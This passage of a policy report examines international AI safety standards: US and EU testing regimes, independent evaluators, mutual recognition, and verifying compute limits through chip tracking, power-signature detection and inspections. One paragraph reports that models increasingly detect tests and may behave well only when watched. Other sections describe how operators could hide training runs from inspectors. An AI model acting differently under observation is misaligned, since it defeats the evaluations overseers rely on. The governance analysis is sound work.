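Other companies took notice, and on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received permission for a broad launch on about July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the courts would quickly block a licensing scheme with no basis in statute. That may be true, but a company losing sales every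 day has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). A ban on such sharing would matter for an international standard because a foreign AI institute cannot test a model it is not allowed to have.

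| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add others | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| What is binding | The AI Act, but not the Code | Export controls, but not the testing framework |
| Before release | The developer reports to the AI Office | The developer may give up to 30 days' access |
| Who can stop a model | The European Commission | The Commerce Department, in the one case so far |
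| What is public | The Act and the Code, but not the full reports on models | The order, but neither the threshold nor the framework |

The EU has published its rules but has barely begun to use them. The United States has shown that it can stop a model within hours, but companies cannot find out in advance what would lead it to do so. The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish its criteria, give Congress its evidence in writing within 48 hours, and let emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless it has new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened a 19-day shutdown, but published criteria might have prevented it or at least given Anthropic a basis for appeal.

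### Why test results do not travel

In December 2024, the American and British AI institutes published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model. The model solved 45% of the American hacking tasks, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. It solved 36% of the British apprentice-level tasks, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. Two regulators who each saw only one of these results would have disagreed about whether hacking ability had jumped.

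Even with identical tasks, the result depends on the testing method. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 10, a tester who allows a single attempt has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while a tester who allows 10 has a 65% chance. The tools that testers give a model, the computing budget and the wording of instructions can also change the score.

The international network of AI institutes has run joint exercises to find such differences. A 2025 exercise tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in 10 languages, covering five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI models that graded the answers also varied in reliability and sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. A later exercise tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. It was meant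 to compare testing methods, so it did not produce pass marks that a government could adopt.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass crude, artificial tests in one country but may fail realistic ones in another. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test, but looking inside requires much deeper access than most developers give outsiders.

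Even if two countries agreed on a score, they might disagree on whether it was acceptable. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google based on how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. The scale needs outside review because the companies it applies to are writing it, but it would have given both sides in June specific criteria to argue about.

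### Independent verification organizations

Governments that do not trust companies' tests and cannot staff their own could rely on independent verification organizations, which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such bodies would need. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their colleagues mostly work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they have some interest in the idea's success.

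An evaluator needs information from the developer, such as training methods, safeguards and earlier test results, and from the businesses that use the model, such as logs and complaints. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write a plan before testing starts, stating what it needs and why. A company that objects proposes an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator can also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a company could avoid a bad result by withholding the evidence for it.

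How to pay evaluators is a harder problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating could go to another agency. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same could happen if AI developers hire their own evaluators. They propose a law requiring companies to pay fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. American companies already pay compulsory fees to finance the board that oversees their auditors. The proposal would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, and bar their staff from assessing companies in which they own shares.

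Current arrangements fall well short of this. In December, the White House published commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company will apparently choose its own auditor. Illinois has gone further and will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by financially independent auditors from 2028. California's new law lets evaluators earn official status but does not require developers to use them.

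Evaluators also need to be independent of governments. The US testing center formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Other countries would hesitate to accept its certificates if they thought politicians had influenced them.

Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to examine everyday harms, such as unfair screening of job applicants, as well as catastrophic risks. National law could reasonably require this, but an international standard that did so would spread a small pool of experts over many more tests, including some for harms that countries can handle by themselves.

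### One model in three markets

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's tests or certificates as its own. Suppose an American company wants to sell a model in the United States, the EU and Japan, and all three have adopted the same standard, which none has yet done. The standard contains four common tests (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and resistance to jailbreaks) and a fifth for safeguards in local languages. An AI institute needs two weeks to arrange secure access, a week for each test and a week to decide, or eight weeks in all.

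With mutual recognition, the American institute runs all five tests. The other two institutes run only their language tests while they wait, then take a week to review the American results.

| | Tests | Weeks until the model is on sale everywhere | Total weeks of institute time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition, one country after another | 15 | 24 | 24 |
| No recognition, all at once | 15 | 8 | 24 |
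| Mutual recognition | 7 | 9 | 16 |

If the countries test in turn, Anthropic, at its summer pace, would produce two more models before the first was on sale everywhere. If they all test at once, the company gets its answer a week sooner than it would with recognition. Recognition therefore mainly saves the institutes' time, which is valuable when there are so few testers. Recognition would also let countries with no testing laboratory use the standard.

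Repeating a test does add some protection, however. Under the earlier rule, a model fails if it succeeds in at least two of 20 attempts at hacking a network. A model that succeeds one time in 10 would fail a single test 61% of the time, but at least one of three separate tests 94% of the time. Recognition would remove that extra protection unless the remaining test became stricter. If one institute ran 60 attempts and failed the model at three or more successes, the same model would fail 95% of the time.

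Kalkar and colleagues warn against automatically applying one jurisdiction's findings in another, because a system's risks change with its setting. This is a good reason for the separate language tests, but a weaker one for repeating hacking tests, since a model that can break into a power network from Texas can also do so from Osaka.

Countries may find it easier to accept each other's evidence than each other's decisions. The EU and the United States, for example, now rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides for itself which drugs to approve. They signed an agreement on inspections in 1998 but began relying on them only in 2017. For AI, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster schedule for governments, with cross-border integration 36 to 60 months after the start.

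### Keeping the standard up to date

A typical ISO standard takes three years to develop. Anthropic alone would release 13 models in that time, at a rate of one every 12 weeks. European standards have been no faster. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for a set of AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Partly because of the delay, the EU has since postponed its rules for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027. Experts wrote the Code of Practice more quickly, in about nine months, but Anthropic would still release about three models in that time.

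Some releases are only modest upgrades and don't need a new standard. But a fixed set of test tasks becomes less useful as models improve, or if the tasks leak into training data. ISO could set the parts of a standard that change slowly, such as who gets access and how they report. AI institutes could revise the tasks, budgets and pass marks every six months, if the treaty or law behind the standard allows this without a new vote.

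If the standard is revised often, a developer might spend months training a model to meet one pass mark and then face another, and a government could quietly loosen a test to help a favored company. The institutes could reduce both risks by publishing each change, with its reasons, a few months before it applies, and by keeping only the test questions secret. They would also need a faster procedure for emergencies, because a few months' notice is too long if somebody finds a way around the safeguards of a model already on sale.

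## Checking compliance across borders

A company could submit one model for testing and deploy another, or a government could train a model in secret and never submit it. States will want assurance that neither is happening before they accept limits on their own AI, and how much assurance they can get depends on what outsiders can observe.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Frontier training is easiest to observe through its physical requirements. It takes thousands of specialized chips, which come from a handful of factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, suppliers can withhold it and anyone can count it. Hundreds of staff may also know about a large project, and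 anyone can query a released model.

An algorithm is hard to observe because it may be only a few pages of code, and small experiments need few chips. A building full of chips also looks the same from outside whether they are answering customers or training a new model. Testing public products does not solve this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests miss private uses, such as cyberattacks or research inside a company, and that a dishonest operator might recognize the testers and fake the answers.

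Limits on research are harder to check than limits on the size of a training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review training on monitored computers for forbidden methods and data. If a rule limited AI-generated training data, for example, they could check the data with software that detects AI-written text. But these inspections would not reveal a small secret data center where somebody develops a better method and then uses it.

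Baker and colleagues started from a framework used by the IAEA and divided the problem into four claims, all of which have to be true:

- Operators describe their declared computing accurately.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- Declared data centers do no large undeclared work.
- No large undeclared clusters of chips exist.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 40% of the time, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 40%.

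### How many chips a hidden training run needs

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work for 90 days. With 86,400 seconds in a day, it performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 chips. Together with their cooling and other equipment, they would use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. That would be hard to hide, but a cheat has several ways to shrink the number:

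| Hidden run | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 32,000 |
| Training lasts 180 days | 16,000 |
| Chips are 2.5 times as fast | 13,000 |
| One year of better algorithms | 11,000 |
| All three changes | 2,100 |
| All three, with three years of better algorithms | 240 |

The faster chip represents roughly the improvement from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell generation. In the table, better algorithms are assumed to cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, so a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take less than 4 × 10^24 three years later. A limit set at 10^26 would not cover the later model, so the limit has to fall as well.

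Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to revise such limits every year or even every couple of months. The proposed limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A single chip from the example would reach the lowest limit in 29 days, so enforcing that limit would mean monitoring almost every advanced chip in the world.

The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips running for months, so 240 chips could go unnoticed within the measurement error. In a declared data center with 100,000 chips, a 2% error in the power estimate could hide 2,000 of them. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a given ability forever, but they think it can be used to monitor the newest abilities, so that governments have time to prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

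A violator could also split its chips among several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that training across many small data centers will work almost as well as training in a single large one. If so, inspectors would have to cover the small data centers too.

### The methods compared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts 10 methods by the cooperation they require. A state can use satellites on its own, but it needs permission to enter a data center, and some methods work only if chip makers change their products. The table combines these methods with later proposals.

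| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Missing or smuggled chips | Unregistered older chips, and what any chip is doing | Low to moderate | Partly in use |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large data centers | Small, buried or disguised ones | Low | In use for other treaties |
| Power meters at data centers | Training during other declared work | Hidden sites and some disguised training | Moderate | Simulations and tests on single chips |
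| On-site inspection | Wrong chip counts and tampering | Hidden sites and activity between visits | High | Ready, but needs many inspectors |
| Re-running samples of work | False records | Hidden sites and cleverly faked data | High unless technology protects secrets | Small pilots |
| Security features on chips | What each chip runs | Older or hacked chips | High | Existing features are probably hackable |
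| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know about | Projects with few, loyal staff | Moderate | Ready where the law protects staff |

### Tracking the chips

Chips are easiest to count where they are made. Only a few factories can produce advanced ones, and all depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and the number of these machines. A register would then list every chip, and owners would report each sale or move. Customs records and bank reports could expose undeclared purchases, although a smuggler can buy through shell companies and a state may be able to make its own chips.

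The record so far is poor. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls, enough for 14 of the 32,000-chip clusters in the example. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from smuggling that investigators have uncovered. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

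Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who compared ways of checking where chips are. Video calls, mailed-in chips and inventory software proved too easy to fool. Only physical inspection and a method based on timing signals met all the criteria. In the timing method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, unless somebody extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another place. Feldgoise and two colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method.

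The chip industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, told a sponsor of the bill that it could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run Nvidia's verification software, and that it will make on-site checks. An international register would need similar commitments from Chinese chip makers.

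### Satellites and power meters

Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a meter across, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from chips. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. But Wasil and colleagues note that a state could hide a data center by building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant, where neither its heat nor its electricity use would stand out.

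A meter on the power supply of a known data center can help show whether it is training AI. During large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data center's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it recognized at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

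Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the chips' workload enormously from cycle to cycle. At its strongest, this hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, it also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held for large runs, the run in the example would need 62,000 to 118,000 chips instead of 32,000, which would make it much easier to find by other means.

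The power readings came from a model of a data center, not a real one, and other machines with a regular cycle also set off the detector. Tests on real hardware have been far smaller. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip, with training hidden in work declared as serving users. Kimpson and colleagues also report the results of *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which used sensors built into the chips. That method identified training with 98% accuracy, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases where the operator disguised it.

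### Inspectors on site

Inspectors inside a data center can compare serial numbers with the register, look for signs of tampering and check the seals on equipment. They can check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

Arms control offers precedents for inspections. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out 18 inspections a year, largely to count missiles, bombers and warheads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection of data centers as "currently deployable" but labor-intensive. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding form, which adds destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

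Inspections work best when they are unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, because an operator who knows the date can move chips out beforehand. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting any member demand an inspection of another at short notice. But no member did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because the demand amounts to a public accusation. Random selection would let inspectors arrive unannounced without accusing anyone.

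### Re-running samples of the work

Suppose an operator declares that a data center spent 90 days training one permitted model. Inspectors could check this afterwards without having watched every chip:

1. During training, the operator saves the code, the data and frequent snapshots of the model.
2. A sealed device computes a hash of each file and gives it to the inspectors. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but does not reveal what the file contains.
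3. The inspectors later pick short stretches of the training at random, and the operator produces the files, which have to match the hashes.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats those stretches and compares the results.
5. The inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in 90 days. A large gap suggests undeclared work.

Checking a random sample of the training takes less computing than repeating all of it. If the operator faked 6,000 of the 129,600 minutes in 90 days, re-running 60 random minutes would catch at least one faked minute 94% of the time. If the training used 32,000 chips, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat those 60 minutes in about 32 hours. However, the operator would need a great deal of storage to save enough data to restart the training from any minute.

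The method can still fail. An operator may be able to construct records that pass a partial re-run, so Baker and colleagues list tests for fake code and data among the unsolved problems. The same computation can also give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which an operator could use to hide cheating.

The inspectors also need to know that the hashes cover everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and timestamp all the data entering and leaving a data center. If an operator did undeclared work, some of the traffic would then match none of the declared work. The design is schematic, and inspectors would need other methods to find hidden data centers.

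### Security features on the chips

A chip could also log what it runs. Secure boot allows the chip to start only with approved system software, which could keep the log. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets a program work on data that the machine's owner cannot read.

Baker and colleagues think that built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but they expect determined attackers to break the current versions. There is a discouraging precedent from 2021, when Nvidia began selling graphics cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed down. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit.

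Trust is another obstacle. China would have to believe that an American chip contains no hidden functions, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Harack and colleagues therefore favor separate devices, such as monitors on network cables. These can use older technology that both sides can inspect, and might take as little as several months of focused effort to build and install.

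### Whistleblowers and interviews

Staff can report violations that no sensor would detect, including forbidden research. The chance that somebody does so depends heavily on how many people know. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. AI may weaken this method over time, because it reduces the number of people a project needs.

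Rewards and legal protection can make whistleblowing more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues report that three people received $83 million in awards for reporting Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

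Laws that protect whistleblowers do little for someone whose own government runs a secret project and can block contact with inspectors. Regular private interviews with many employees would help, because nobody could tell which of them had reported something to the inspectors. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants without permission, but a government may be unable to show its evidence to others without exposing the source.

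### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors can do their assigned job well and still miss a weapons program. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the research center at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place, but they did not establish that Iraq had declared everything. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no right to visit routinely.

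The agency's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997, six years after the discovery. States that accept it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there. They can also swab surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past work. But each state chooses whether to accept the protocol. For most EU members it took effect only in 2004, and Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it.

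An AI agreement that let inspectors into only declared data centers would repeat the mistake. There would not be six years to correct it, since the earlier worked example allowed seven to 33 months for the whole process.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's tools could contribute to AI governance. How well they transfer depends on the differences between chips and fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The IAEA has assumed for decades that a bomb might take as little as eight kilograms of plutonium, while the number of chips in the example fell from 32,000 to 240. Unlike fissile material, a removed chip leaves no particles for inspectors to find. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an undeclared stock is suspicious in itself, whereas the same chip can be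 used for a chatbot or a forbidden training run.

One advantage for inspectors is that chips become outdated. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, but a state that hides a stock of chips and cannot replace them falls further behind the frontier each year.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Closer inspections could give inspectors more opportunity to steal secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies feared for their trade secrets and lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspection system. AI raises both concerns because a model's weights can be commercially valuable and militarily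 useful, and a thief can copy them.

Governments can avoid part of the conflict between inspection and secrecy by choosing where to build AI data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping them away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see nothing else of value, and away from other computing that uses a lot of power, which would make power readings harder to interpret. It describes both rules as feasible within one to two years.

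To check the models themselves, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that rival governments build and guard together. The developer submits its encrypted model, with proof that this is the model it actually uses, and the inspector submits encrypted tests. The computers run the tests and release only the result, so the developer never sees the tests and the inspector never obtains the model. Even a test designed to steal information could extract very little through a single "pass" or "fail". The same facility could also re-run samples of training. The proposal depends on both sides trusting the building, the chips and the software, and on regular inspections of the data centers that supply the evidence.

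Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two newer projects. Amodo is building a system that uses taps on network cables and re-runs samples of work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A start-up called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies would benefit from demand for verification, so published failures will be more informative than their forecasts. A rack holds at most dozens of chips, while a frontier data center holds tens of thousands.

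In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. A year later, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately, as Fortune (2026) reports. Any agreement before about 2030 may therefore have to rely on surprise visits, informants and chip counts. These can show roughly how much computing power a state has, but not reliably how the state uses it. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

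## Enforcing the standard against those who break or refuse it

Who can penalize a violator depends on whether it is a company, a government that joined the agreement or a government that stayed out.

| Violator | Tools that can reach it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company in a member state | Fines, loss of a license, withdrawal of the model, lawsuits | Its home government may protect it |
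| A member state that breaks its word | Critical audits, loss of certification, trade limits, withdrawal by other members | Other members may not want to bear the cost |
| A state that never joined | Import bans, chip controls, offers of help if it joins | It may have other suppliers and customers |

National law works best on companies, because a regulator can order them to stop. Fines alone may be too small. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, so a large company that gained more than that by skipping a test would profit even if it were certain to be fined. Ordering a company to withdraw its model is a stronger penalty, because the company loses more the longer it refuses to comply. But these penalties don't help if the company's own government chooses not to enforce them.

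### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to put pressure on such governments, which they call jurisdictional certification. It would work as follows:

1. An international AI organization writes minimum standards for national oversight. For example, a country might have to license any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any data center with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
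2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its regulator checks the companies. A country without the staff for this can ask the organization to do the checking.
3. The organization audits the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
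5. Members refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After some time, a country has to adopt both trade limits to keep its own certificate.

National regulators would keep most company secrets, so the United States and China might accept this arrangement more readily than they would accept international inspectors. Sanctions are often weak because each member would rather let the others punish a violator. The last step addresses this by applying the trade limits automatically, so members would have to act together to prevent them.

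The same feature makes the scheme fragile. Suppose access to the whole AI market is worth 10 to each country, and complying costs some countries 2, others 4 and others 6. If members make up 70% of the market, access to them is worth 7, and every country gains by joining. If a member with 35% of the market leaves, access is worth only 3.5, so the countries with costs of 4 and 6 would do better outside. If they leave too, the market shrinks further. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off this kind of cascade.

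The scheme also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could move a forbidden project into those services. Members could forbid companies from building products on an open-weight model from an uncertified country, but they could not stop a criminal from downloading the model.

### The record of exclusion

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of international treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects. Agreements that members enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

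The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example. From 1990, its members could not import ozone-destroying chemicals from nonmembers, and they later stopped exporting the chemicals to nonmembers too. A nonmember could avoid these trade restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's rules. Twenty-four countries signed in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the UN had joined. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join but cut its use of the chemicals to avoid the restrictions. The protocol also succeeded because companies had found substitutes and a fund gave money to poorer members.

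The protocol's members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on goods "whose supply chains embody AI" would face the same problem, since a shirt or an engine part carries no trace of the model that helped design it. Members could enforce such a ban against chatbots and software from known companies, but against little else.

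The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies on publicity. Its grey list names countries that have promised to fix weak controls, and its black list names those whose banks other countries should treat with special caution. By October 2022, the task force had publicly identified 98 countries and removed 72 after they made reforms. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in an International Monetary Fund paper (2021) that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But the task force has found that countries are better at passing laws than at applying them, and nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know how far it has fallen.

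The lists have not worked on every country. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for more than a decade, probably because other sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks. The task force had not put Russia on either list by the end of 2025, though it suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation regulators since 1992. If a regulator falls short of ICAO's standards, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, and India approved hiring 75 more inspectors and regained its rating within 15 months. Mexico took 28 months after a downgrade in 2021. Thailand took more than nine years, but its airlines had stopped flying to the United States, so they had little to lose. But when ICAO issued a separate warning about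 Thailand in 2015, nearby countries limited new flights by Thai airlines, and Thailand resolved that problem in just over two years.

Exclusion worked when the excluders controlled something the target badly wanted and could not get elsewhere. It also helped that the target knew what to fix and had the means to fix it. For example, after a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO and experts from four countries trained the country's staff. Officials could also easily identify what they were excluding, such as a drum of chemicals or an aircraft, and they lost little by excluding it.

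AI meets these conditions only in part. Most countries would miss the leading American models if they lost access, but they could replace them with Chinese open-weight ones. Countries also cannot know what to fix until somebody writes the standard.

### Import bans and trade law

A government whose companies lost sales because of an import ban could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). How far trade law covers AI is debatable, but Trager and colleagues think a well-designed ban would be legal. WTO rules let members restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A ban might also have to pass a "necessity test", based on the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributes to it, how much trade the ban blocks, and whether a milder measure would be enough. An agreed international standard would help on most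 of these points.

The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it insisted on American methods and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that worked about as well, and in 2001 the judges upheld the ban. A certificate for AI oversight would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it were likewise based on results and any country could earn it.

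The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the final ruling by appealing. That makes an import ban less risky for the countries that impose it. It also leaves a country with little protection if rivals refuse to certify it for political reasons.

### Chip controls as leverage

The United States already denies advanced chips to some countries, though for its own security and not to enforce an international standard. Until recently, its rules covered the sale of chips much better than their rental. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access through the cloud as the "path of least resistance" for Chinese companies.

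A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) adds that data centers serving such companies must identify their end users. Suppliers also need licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of diversion.

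The threshold for "significant" computing equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Under the earlier assumptions about hidden training runs, that many would take about seven months to match the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, and more than 50 years to match Grok 4. The rule adds up chips across linked data centers, but a company might still stay below the threshold at each site by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

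Nobody can yet measure the rule's effect on Chinese developers, because data centers that already served them have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. That is only two months more than their average lag since 2023 in Epoch AI's data. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, so that average already reflects the earlier controls.

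Smuggling makes the effect even harder to judge. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models although the company had comparatively little computing power. But *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 is weak evidence that developers can manage without such chips.

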